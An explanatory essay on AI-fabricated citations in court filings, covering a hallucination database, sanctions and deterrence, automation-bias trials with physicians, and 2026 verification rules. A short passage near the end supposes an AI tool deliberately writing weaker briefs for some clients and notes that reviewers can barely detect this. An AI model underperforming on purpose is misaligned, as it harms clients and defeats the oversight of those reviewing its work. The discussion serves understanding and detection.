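Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database in April 2025 because he could find little data on how often AI-invented material reached the courts. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries by 23 November 2026. Charlotin normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Many of the courts only issued a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

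Most of the American entries involve people who represented themselves, not lawyers. Two counts a year apart give almost the same split. The earlier count comes from Pfefferkorn's analysis *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, published at Stanford.

| American entries | October 2025 (Pfefferkorn) | October 2026 (Vaquill) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 114 | 587 |
| Self-represented people | 160 | 885 |
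| Lawyers' share of the two groups | 42% | 40% |

By year of decision, Vaquill's lawyer entries rise from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. Several other changes could explain part of this rise, so it doesn't prove that lawyers became more careless or that sanctions failed. Lawyers used AI much more. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private American firms said they used generative AI at work. Judges and opponents also learned to suspect a case they couldn't find. And the database began in April 2025, so Charlotin had to look for decisions from 2023 and 2024 after the fact, when some would have been hard to trace.

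The effects of modest changes like these multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that lawyers filed three times as many AI-assisted papers in 2025 as in 2024, opponents and judges noticed twice the share of errors, and a noticed error was 2.5 times as likely to be recorded in the database. The count would rise 15-fold, about the increase from 14 to 207, even if lawyers checked as carefully as before.

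The numbers have fallen more recently. Robert reports that Charlotin counted 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. These figures seem to cover all countries and all kinds of filers. The latest ones will probably grow, because Charlotin finds some decisions late. His database gained 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but he had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably from earlier quarters.

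Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the tools make errors less often, and we cannot tell from the figures whether lawyers inspect more or recognise errors better. Charlotin has built a citation checker, which might give him a reason to stress the danger, but he told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

The database also provides little information about errors of omission, because they seldom give a judge a reason to write about AI. These errors could have become more or less common since 2023 without changing Charlotin's totals.

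Even invented cases sometimes go unnoticed. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge issued an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on nonexistent cases. The appeals court noticed in 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500. If the wife had not appealed, the order would probably have stood.

### Who the lawyers were

Pfefferkorn's sample covers American court orders from June 2023 to October 2025. The 114 cases involved 129 law firms or public offices. Half of these were solo practices, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side submitted the filing with AI errors in 56% of the cases, and the defendant's side did in 31%.

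These proportions do not show that small firms are more careless, because small firms and solo lawyers dominate the American profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, and she did not compare their share of the errors with their share of court filings. But solo lawyers work without a colleague to read their drafts, and the ABA's 2020 survey found that few had access to technology training.

Large firms have made the same mistakes. Pfefferkorn's sample includes two with more than 1,000 lawyers, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan. The K&L Gates case, *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), began when a lawyer at a smaller firm used AI tools to outline a brief. Lawyers at K&L Gates worked the outline into the brief without checking its citations. Michael Wilner, who was handling the dispute for the court, admitted that the invented authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he tried to read them.

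Most orders do not identify the tool, and in Vaquill's count only 117 of the 587 lawyer entries name one. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and between 30 and 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, which is a sizeable share given that many lawyers buy these products expecting them to be safer. These counts don't show which tools fail most often, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with each one.

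### The reasons they gave

Many of the lawyers said they did not know that AI could invent cases. This was believable in early 2023, but less so after *Mata*, Opinion 512 and regular news stories, although Pfefferkorn thinks some lawyers never read them. She suggests that every court might have to make every lawyer acknowledge the risk in writing, and expects that some would sign and then file invented cases anyway.

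Other lawyers trusted a person, as Cohen's lawyer did. Many were short of time. Pfefferkorn mentions heavy caseloads, illness and caring for relatives, and notes that lawyers made mistakes for these reasons long before AI. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), a lawyer in Oklahoma said he had used ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive. The program altered his citations, and he did not check them again. The judge found 14 invented cases in 11 filings, and his side had to pay $23,495.90. In a suit against the retailer Overstock, a lawyer told the federal district court in Kansas that he had used AI to research and draft a brief and had not confirmed the authorities it produced.

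The people who gave these explanations were hoping for leniency, so they had a reason to plead ignorance rather than indifference. Some of the cases are also hard to explain by ignorance.

The clearest case is *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, in the Delaware Court of Chancery. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief in January 2026, and five days later the defendants told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer responsible led his firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm had adopted an AI policy and trained over 200 staff. When he filed a correction, he removed the quotation marks from the invented passages but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the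 firm.

Delaware was the first state to adopt Comment 8, and this lawyer had about as much training and responsibility for AI as a practising lawyer is likely to have. He had the knowledge he needed and still didn't open the cases, even after his opponents had told him where to look. The firm in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* likewise had a written policy on checking. These two cases show that a lawyer can understand the risk and still fail to check, but they cannot show that training and policies are useless, since nobody counts the errors that they prevent.

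### Whether the penalties deter

Rodriguez sets out the usual theory of deterrence, in which penalties work better when they are more certain, severe and swift. He found that Rule 11 fines on individual lawyers had ranged from $250 to $7,500, and concludes that current sanctions have failed to deter. Several judges agree. One in Indiana wrote in May 2025 that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent", in a case where a lawyer had filed nonexistent citations three times.

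A simple calculation shows why small fines might fail. All the figures are invented. Suppose that properly checking an AI-drafted filing takes two hours of a lawyer's time, worth $600. Without the check, there is a 5% chance that the filing contains a false citation. If it does, there is a 20% chance that a court sanctions the lawyer, and the fine is $5,000. Then

expected fine = 5% × 20% × $5,000 = $50

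A lawyer who cared only about money would skip the check, saving $600 and risking an average of $50 in fines. The fine would have to be $60,000, or $600 ÷ (5% × 20%), for the two to be equal. This result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Expected fine | Fine needed to match $600 |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $50 | $60,000 |
| Courts sanction every false citation | $250 | $12,000 |
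| A better tool, with a 0.5% chance of a false citation | $5 | $600,000 |

The second row shows that certainty alone would not be enough at current fines. The third shows that as tools improve, the expected fine shrinks with the error rate, but checking takes as long as before. A self-interested lawyer therefore has less reason to check, even though the remaining errors may be just as harmful to the clients they affect.

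Langham (2026) advises Maryland lawyers to treat AI output like a first-day clerk's draft, auditing every line and checking every citation. That could easily take two hours. Software that only confirms that the cited cases exist might cost a few dollars, well below the $50 expected fine. Fines of this size could therefore persuade lawyers to run the software but give them no financial reason to read the cases. Invented cases would then become rarer, but false descriptions of real cases, like those in *Leiske*, would still get through.

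The first of two good replies to this calculation is that a fine is only a small part of what a sanction costs a lawyer. News reports name the lawyer, clients may leave, and a bar authority may suspend the lawyer's licence. Six months without work would cost a lawyer who earns $120,000 a year $60,000. That is exactly the loss needed for checking to break even, if the lawyer expects every sanction to bring such a suspension. But suspensions are much rarer than fines, and a lawyer with few regular clients may have little reputation to lose.

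The other reply is that many of these lawyers were not making a calculation. Schwartz did not weigh $600 against $50, because he thought the cases were real. A higher fine won't deter someone who doesn't know about the risk, and will do little to deter someone who remembers it only after a deadline. Some lawyers reoffend even when they have strong reasons to be careful. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one case, including one with four cases in 30 days. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, who were caught citing invented cases in 2026 and then filed a corrected brief that contained more invented cases.

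Still, the judges who conclude that deterrence has failed are looking only at the lawyers who were not deterred. A lawyer who read about *Mata* and began looking up every case before citing it would not appear in a sanctions order or in Charlotin's database. There may be many such lawyers, but we cannot tell how many from the number of offenders.

Self-represented people offer a rough comparison. They use many of the same AI tools and courts can penalise them too, but they have no licence or professional reputation to lose. If the threat of losing these had made lawyers much more careful over time, lawyers' share of the American entries should have fallen. It fell only slightly, from 42% in October 2025 to 40% a year later. Lawyers accounted for 39% of the entries added between the two counts (473, compared with 725 for self-represented people). This is weak evidence that the threat made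 little extra difference in that year. Lawyers may have taken up AI faster than the public did, which would hide an improvement, and most of them already knew about *Mata* before the year began.

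## What experiments show about professionals catching AI errors

Sanctions orders record only the errors that somebody noticed, usually after the lawyer had missed them. To measure how often professionals catch errors, researchers have to know about every error in the output, so they plant errors or use questions with known answers. Medical researchers have done this several times with practising doctors, but legal researchers have mostly measured how often the tools fail.

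### How often legal tools err

The two best-known measurements come from Stanford and are now mainly of historical interest. A 2024 study asked general chatbots about federal court cases. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), their answers were false between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. A 2025 study tested research products sold to lawyers, which search a legal database and write an answer from what they find. Searching a database helped. Williams puts the products' share of incorrect or unsupported answers at 17% to 33%, and *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives 43% for GPT-4 in the same comparison.

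Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. A citation counted as fabricated if it matched no case or matched a case with a different name, so these figures exclude real cases that the models misdescribed.

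Even a low fabrication rate per citation can leave many documents with at least one fabricated citation. If fabrications occurred independently, a document with 20 citations would contain at least one 22% of the time at GPT-4o's rate and 74% of the time at GPT-5.1's rate. Fabrications probably cluster, which would lower both figures. But Liu and colleagues also found that newer models include more citations per document and choose less famous cases, so the reader has more to check.

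In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) analysed eight systems that researchers had built to answer questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Depending on the system and the law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support. The most accurate system, which used GPT-5, made unsupported claims in 20% of its answers on data protection. Only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, but its average answer made about 18 claims. Half of the faulty answers had just one unsupported claim, which a reader would have had to find in a long and otherwise sound answer.

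(The 8% may be too low. It comes from the same system's answers on the civil code, where a stricter measure that counts only contradicted claims, and so ought to be lower, came out at 17%.)

The newest model in either of these tests dates from late 2025, so current tools may do better.

### Why attention falls as a tool gets better

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when other evidence should have led the user to reject it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. It also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

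| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the image in front of them each time, so they had the evidence to disagree with the AI. The drop in accuracy somewhat overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because the comparison is with accuracy when the suggestions were right, and those may have helped. But it's hard to believe that inexperienced radiologists would have been right only one time in five without the AI.

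Ten good suggestions were enough to produce this effect, and a good tool provides far more. If 20% of a tool's outputs contain an error, a lawyer who checks 50 of them will find about ten errors and has good reason to keep checking. If the rate is 2%, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 contains an error, and the lawyer may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. Williams also mentions what legal scholars call the verification-value paradox, a related problem in which checking everything properly can use up most of the time the tool saved.

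Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that the timing of the errors makes this worse. In their simplified mathematical model of a chatbot, based on *Mata*, the software produces sound legal analysis before it invents a case, and by then the lawyer has learned to trust it. The model reduces a huge system to a single component with hand-picked numbers, so it cannot show how often real chatbots behave this way. But even if errors fall at random, a lawyer who checks only the first third of a draft will miss about two-thirds of them.

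### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the closest thing to a direct test of competence duties, a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

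| Average over six cases | Error-free advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

If the errors did not lower accuracy in the three cases with sound advice, the rate of correct first-choice diagnoses fell by about 37 percentage points in the three with erroneous advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who did.

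A lawyer in North Carolina, which requires one hour of technology courses a year, would need 20 years to accumulate as much training as the physicians had. That training did not make the physicians reliable at catching errors, which suggests that a short course would not do so either.

However, the trial cannot show that the training failed, because every participant had received it and untrained physicians might have done even worse. It also had no group working without AI, so its results could reflect physicians adopting the AI's wrong diagnoses, lacking the help that good advice would have given them, or both. To separate these effects and measure the value of training, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to training or no training, and to sound advice, flawed advice or no advice.

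Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, isolated the first effect by recording each physician's answer before they saw the AI's. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw the answer chosen by an AI system called CORA and the textbook and guideline passages it cited. They had to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

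CORA helped overall, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these (65%) and gave it up in the other 17.

Participants had to rate every passage before they could continue, so the study design required inspection. In the catch-rate formula, the errors they missed were therefore failures of recognition. A court rule requiring lawyers to read the sources would presumably leave many such errors uncaught.

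The citations seem to have made CORA's errors harder to recognize. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the passages supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. A passage about the right disease can appear to support an answer it doesn't establish, much as a real case on the right subject can appear to support a false account of its holding.

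These groups are small, and the researchers did not control which passages looked convincing. Physicians may have rated CORA's sources more favorably because it had already persuaded them, rather than being persuaded by the sources. Still, even the overall figure of 65% means that doctors answering questions in their own specialty failed to catch about a third of these errors.

### What expertise and training add

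Experience in the field helps professionals catch AI errors. In the mammography experiment, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. Their advantage came from knowing mammograms, and a duty to understand technology would not give them that knowledge.

Most of the evidence on AI training is about using good advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes an earlier trial in Pakistan, which 58 physicians completed after AI training. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources.

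That benefit is much larger than the one Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. The 50 physicians in that trial scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Training may explain part of the difference, but the physicians in Pakistan also started from a much lower score, so they had more room to improve.

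In both trials the model working alone did better than the physicians who used it, by 11.5 points in Pakistan, so the physicians must have ignored or overridden a good deal of correct advice. A course can fix this and raise average scores by teaching people to rely on the tool more readily. But if they also become more likely to accept its mistakes, their catch rate will fall, and average scores alone will not reveal the drop.

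Seeing AI make mistakes may do more than instruction to make people check its output. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students, few of whom had much formal AI training. Students who had seen fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, while those who had never seen one rated theirs at 2.8. The causation could run the other way, since students who check more will find more fabrications. But if seeing errors does make people careful, they may become less careful as tools improve and errors become rarer.

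How long any benefit lasts is unknown. The trial with planted errors tested physicians once, and did not bring them back a year later.

### When people resist bad advice

Some studies are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and only 12 assessments, one for every ten AI errors, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. The pathologists may have caught fewer than 90% of the errors, because they might have got some of the other cases wrong even without the AI. Even so, they seem to have handled AI errors far better than the radiologists did, and these were errors that the system made by itself.

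In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted 24% of the incorrect outputs from one AI system and 27% of those from another, but they were only rating the outputs, not making decisions about a patient. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians rarely switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, but were more easily misled when the AI's output came early.

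*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides rarer evidence from real consultations. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of doctors who had not. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they caught.

A person and an AI can also do better together than either does alone, if they make different mistakes and the person can tell which of them is right. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, note that earlier research has often found such gains. In their own experiment, participants achieved only part of the possible improvement. The researchers gave 400 online workers difficult logic questions from the American law school entrance test, with AI advice that was right half the time by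 design. Alone, participants got 36% right. They would have got 62% right if they had chosen the correct answer whenever they or the AI had it. With the advice, they got 46%, slightly less than the 50% they would have got by following the AI every time.

Trials with physicians have had much the same results. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several, including a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested the AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but they did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

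Review could still be worthwhile even if it slightly lowers the average score, because an average counts all mistakes equally and a reviewer might stop the few that would do the most damage. The trials give no direct evidence that reviewers do this.

### Warnings, highlighting and explanations

If people are poor at telling good output from bad, the tool might help them. Bo and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, on the logic questions and on a second task, guessing the number of beans in a jar from photographs. Participants answered, saw the advice and answered again. Some saw the advice with a standard disclaimer asking them to verify it, some saw it with highlights on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and some saw the reasoning without the answer.

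Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. On those questions, both withholding the answer and highlighting made people more sceptical of bad advice, but apparently also made them less likely to use good advice. People also took longer when the answer was withheld. Bo and colleagues doubt that the disclaimer would keep working, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears every time.

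The participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. It tended to rise more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the AI's advice than after they had chosen correctly. If a rule required users to check whatever they felt unsure about, they would therefore miss many errors.

Results with physicians are not much better than those with online workers answering puzzles for a small bonus. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. In another, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

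Asking users to commit to an answer before they see the AI's seems more promising, because it gives them something to compare the AI's answer with. Bo and colleagues did this in every version of their experiment, on the grounds that showing the advice immediately can increase over-reliance. But users who do the work themselves first lose much of the time the AI would have saved them.

### What trials in law have measured

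The experiments in law have used students, and have mainly measured whether AI makes their work faster and better. In an early experiment with GPT-4, described in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, students worked much faster, but the quality of their work did not improve.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* tested two newer kinds of tool, the reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent, a product that draws on a legal database. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), a magazine of the University of Michigan's law school, 127 students each completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. They did two without AI and two with each tool. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% on five of the tasks. Work done with Vincent contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones.

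This measures the errors left in the finished work, which depend on both the tool and the student. Vincent's good result could mean that it made few errors or that students caught the ones it made. With o1-preview, some errors got past the students, but we don't know what share.

A second trial, which Midwest Frontier AI dates to April 2026, involved about 100 students at the University of Minnesota. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early in an assignment did better later, even after the researchers took it away. This gives some reason to doubt that using AI must erode the skills needed to check it. The researchers also found risks in using AI to revise legal analysis.

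None of these trials planted errors in the AI's work and counted how many the students found. Such a test would be fairly easy to run with practising lawyers. A firm could give its associates AI-drafted briefs with ten known errors, some of them omissions, and compare those who had taken a course with those who had not.

### Which failures a user could see at all

Most of the experiments tested wrong answers that the user could see and question, but some failures in legal work are much harder to see.

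| Failure | What the user sees | How someone could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A citation that leads nowhere | Look it up |
| Wrong holding | A real case with a false description | Read the case and understand it |
| Missed authority | Nothing | Know the law already, or repeat the research |
| Skewed argument | True statements with misleading emphasis | Form an independent view, or compare many outputs |
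| Deliberately bad work | What looks like an honest attempt | Compare the tool's work on matched tasks |

A user can catch an invented case by searching for it, which takes effort but no judgement. Catching a wrong holding takes more than a search. Liu and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania filing in which a lawyer cited a genuine appeals court decision for a rule about proving defamation. The citation details were correct, but the court had not stated that rule. A lawyer who confirmed only that the case was real would have accepted the citation. CORA's persuasive citations suggest that some lawyers would accept it even after reading the decision.

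Physicians defended 65% of right answers against CORA, but in those cases the AI made a visible claim that they could reject. The figure therefore doesn't show how often users notice that an AI has missed an authority.

An argument can be skewed even if every sentence in it is true. The user can cause this by asking for a one-sided answer, as when a lawyer asks a model to support a weak position and may get that support without being told how weak the position is. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* describes this as the most likely danger for people who represent themselves, whose mistaken assumptions about the law can become the basis for the model's answer.

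The tool can also introduce skew, which a single user has little chance of detecting. Suppose a tool recommends settlement in 60% of disputes, but sound advice would recommend it in 50%. Each recommendation could be reasonable by itself, and someone would need to review about 190 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the skew. A vendor or a large firm could do that, but a solo lawyer probably could not.

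Deliberately bad work would be the hardest to detect. Suppose an AI tool can write a strong brief but produces a weaker one for a certain kind of client. The lawyer sees only the weaker brief and has no way of knowing the tool could do better, because difficult tasks often go badly even when the tool isn't underperforming on purpose.

To find out whether an AI tool's work varies by client, a firm would need to give it the same legal problem many times, changing only the client, and compare the results. Reading one brief carefully would be a poor way to detect this. None of the trials with physicians or law students tested for this kind of failure.

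### When the tool acts before anyone reviews

So far, the AI has produced something that a professional can review before using it. An AI agent instead carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as searching files, sending messages or submitting forms. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate a model's output, the decision based on it and the action that follows, and argue for control at the moment of action. A lawyer decides whether to file an AI-drafted brief and files it herself, so she can take an hour or a week to read it first. But an agent that searches a client's mailbox and sends the results to the opponent can complete all three steps before the lawyer checks its work.

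The user can still limit beforehand what the agent may do. Unlike review, this does not depend on recognising an error. A lawyer who prevents the agent from sending anything outside the firm stops it from leaking privileged documents, including those the lawyer would not have recognised as privileged. A duty to understand technology could help here, because setting sensible limits requires knowing what the agent can access.

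The user can also require the agent to ask for approval before important actions. This restores the review step, but in conditions that favour automation bias. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and one a week is harmful, the user will review hundreds of good requests for each harmful one, whereas the radiologists had seen only ten good suggestions before the bad ones began. Requiring approval only for rare and serious actions should work better, because the user has fewer requests to read and more reason to read them.

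A request for approval may also come too late to reveal an earlier mistake. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error is 18%. A poorly chosen search term at step three might leave out half of the relevant e-mails. The user who approves the final message at step 20 would see only the half that the agent found.

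Once an agent has acted, the user can only try to repair the damage, and whether repair is possible depends on what the agent did. A lawyer who discovers a false citation can often withdraw the filing within the 21 days that Rule 11 allows, but cannot undo the disclosure of a client's settlement strategy once an opponent has read it.

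## 2026: courts move from requiring understanding to requiring checks

In 2026 several American states began writing a specific check into their court rules. Comment 8 tells lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of technology, and Opinion 512 tells them to verify AI output as far as the tool and task require. The new rules and proposals are narrower. They make whoever signs a filing responsible for ensuring that the cases it cites exist and, in some versions, that they stand for what the filing claims, which a judge can test by looking up the cases.

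### Four states and a federal proposal

| State | What the signer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Part 161 | Review the paper and ensure it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material | In force since 1 June 2026, but the duty to check applies only where a court adopts the model rule |
| Florida, Rule 2.515 | Represent that the authorities exist and are accurately cited | In force since 15 June 2026 |
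| Texas, Rule 13 | Verify the filing's accuracy, including that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Proposed in June 2026, with 1 October as the expected start |
| California, ethics rule on candour | Verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate | Proposed; comments closed on 6 August 2026 |

The model rule in the New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) combines the old approach with the new one. Anyone who uses AI to prepare a court paper "is expected to understand" the tool's capabilities and limitations and "is required to carefully review the paper". The threat of sanctions applies to the review requirement. However, the order only encourages courts to adopt the rule.

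New York judges could already punish fabrications under an existing rule, which treats a signature as certifying a reasonable inquiry. *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (Rovini, 2026) describes a foreclosure appeal in which the borrower's side cited at least 23 invented cases across five filings, more than half of them after the bank had raised the problem. Relying on that rule, the appeals court fined the lawyer $5,000 for the fabrications and another $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal.

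Florida went further. Under the amendment in the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), everyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Unlike the older clause about having good grounds for a filing, this one is not limited to the best of the signer's knowledge and belief. Read literally, it means that a lawyer who checked carefully but missed an invented case has made a false representation. That lawyer would probably have satisfied Rule 11. Florida judges can still excuse the lawyer, because sanctions are optional.

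The Texas proposal has the same structure and is more explicit about what to verify. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) covers invented quotations and holdings as well as invented cases. An official comment excludes disputes over how to interpret or apply real ones. This distinction will sometimes be hard to make, since a lawyer who misdescribes a decision can defend the description as an ambitious interpretation. The court expected the rule to take effect on 1 October, but later that month Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) still described it as a proposal.

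Demir also reports that California's proposal had still not been adopted in October. It would amend the ethics rule on candour to the court, so a lawyer who skipped the check, unlike one who ignores Comment 8, could be disciplined for breaking a rule.

Other rulemakers have preferred disclosure. JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* mentions a neighbouring federal district where lawyers must certify on a brief's first page that they used generative AI. A New York bill described in the New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* would require an affidavit disclosing the use of AI and certifying that a person verified the result. New York's court system decided against disclosure because the duty of accuracy covers every filing, however the lawyer wrote it. Florida's supreme court barred local courts from requiring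 disclosure after several had created a "patchwork" of obligations. Disclosure can help a judge decide where to look for errors, but it will become less useful as more lawyers use AI and nearly every brief includes a disclosure.

Rule 11 still requires only a reasonable inquiry. Rodriguez wants official guidance on what that means for AI output. Lawyers would at least have to confirm that each authority exists and supports the point it is cited for, and review AI-written arguments for logic, clarity and merit. He would also apply the objective standard when judges raise a violation themselves, which would end the split over whether bad faith is required. Judges could also award the opponent's legal fees in those cases.

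Rodriguez's most debatable change would remove the 21-day grace period for nonexistent authorities. At present, a lawyer whose opponent finds an invented case can withdraw it without penalty and cite another in the next brief. But the grace period also encourages quick correction, which stops a judge from relying on the invented case. Rodriguez partly preserves that incentive by letting judges consider a withdrawal when they set the penalty.

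His draft is also narrower than he intends. He indicates in his note that it should cover invented quotations and false statements of law, but the proposed text mentions only "non-existent legal authorities". Misdescriptions of real authorities are common. By Demir's count, 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for.

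### Opponents and judges as further checks

Judges increasingly expect lawyers to check the other side's citations too. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal from September 2025. The court found the appeal frivolous and fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. But it refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side had not reported the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them from the court. In November, a Minnesota trial court in *Nuvola v. Wright* found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up his opponent's nonexistent cases. The court did not sanction him, but it held that lawyers must do "a basic cite-check" of each other's briefs.

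The harshest result came in March 2026, in a dispute between former partners Leslie Ann Munoz and Joan Pablo Torres Campos over their dog. Munoz's lawyer had cited two invented cases in a letter. Torres's lawyer replied without noticing, then cited the same cases in a draft order, which the judge adopted. On appeal, Torres argued that the judge had relied on fake law. The appeals court agreed but held that Torres had forfeited the argument because his own lawyer had drafted the order.

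Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope". Rule 11 also makes it awkward to do what these judges want. In an example from Rodriguez, a lawyer who finds invented cases in her opponent's brief must wait 21 days before filing a motion for sanctions. She can use her own brief to alert the judge sooner, but then she can't recover her costs under the rule.

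An opponent's check can still help, because the opponent wants to find mistakes. If the lawyer who files a brief catches 72% of the tool's errors and the opponent catches half of the rest, only 14% reach the judge. This assumes that the two lawyers overlook different things, which was not true in the dog case. Relying on the opponent also moves work to a client who did nothing wrong. A federal judge in Mississippi, whom Rodriguez quotes, called this a "creation-response imbalance", because one side can generate a false brief with a click and the other must examine every citation. If the opponent has no lawyer, there may be no second check.

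Judges are the last readers, and they make these mistakes too. The dog case and the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam* both involved orders that a party's lawyer had drafted. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled rulings and later acknowledged that people in their chambers had used AI to prepare them. Williams cites a survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60% reported using at least one AI tool in their work, and 30% used AI for legal research.

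New York's court system has an internal policy telling its judges and staff that general-purpose AI tools are unsuitable for legal research and writing. But the new signing rules cover only lawyers and parties. A judge who issues an order based on an invented case faces no sanctions motion, and the losing party may have to appeal to get the order corrected.

### Rules that call for missing evidence

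Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, argues that the rules require knowledge nobody has: how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are, and how easily someone can catch them. Existing studies measure failure rates for a few tools at particular times, but barely examine how serious the failures are or how easy they are to catch.

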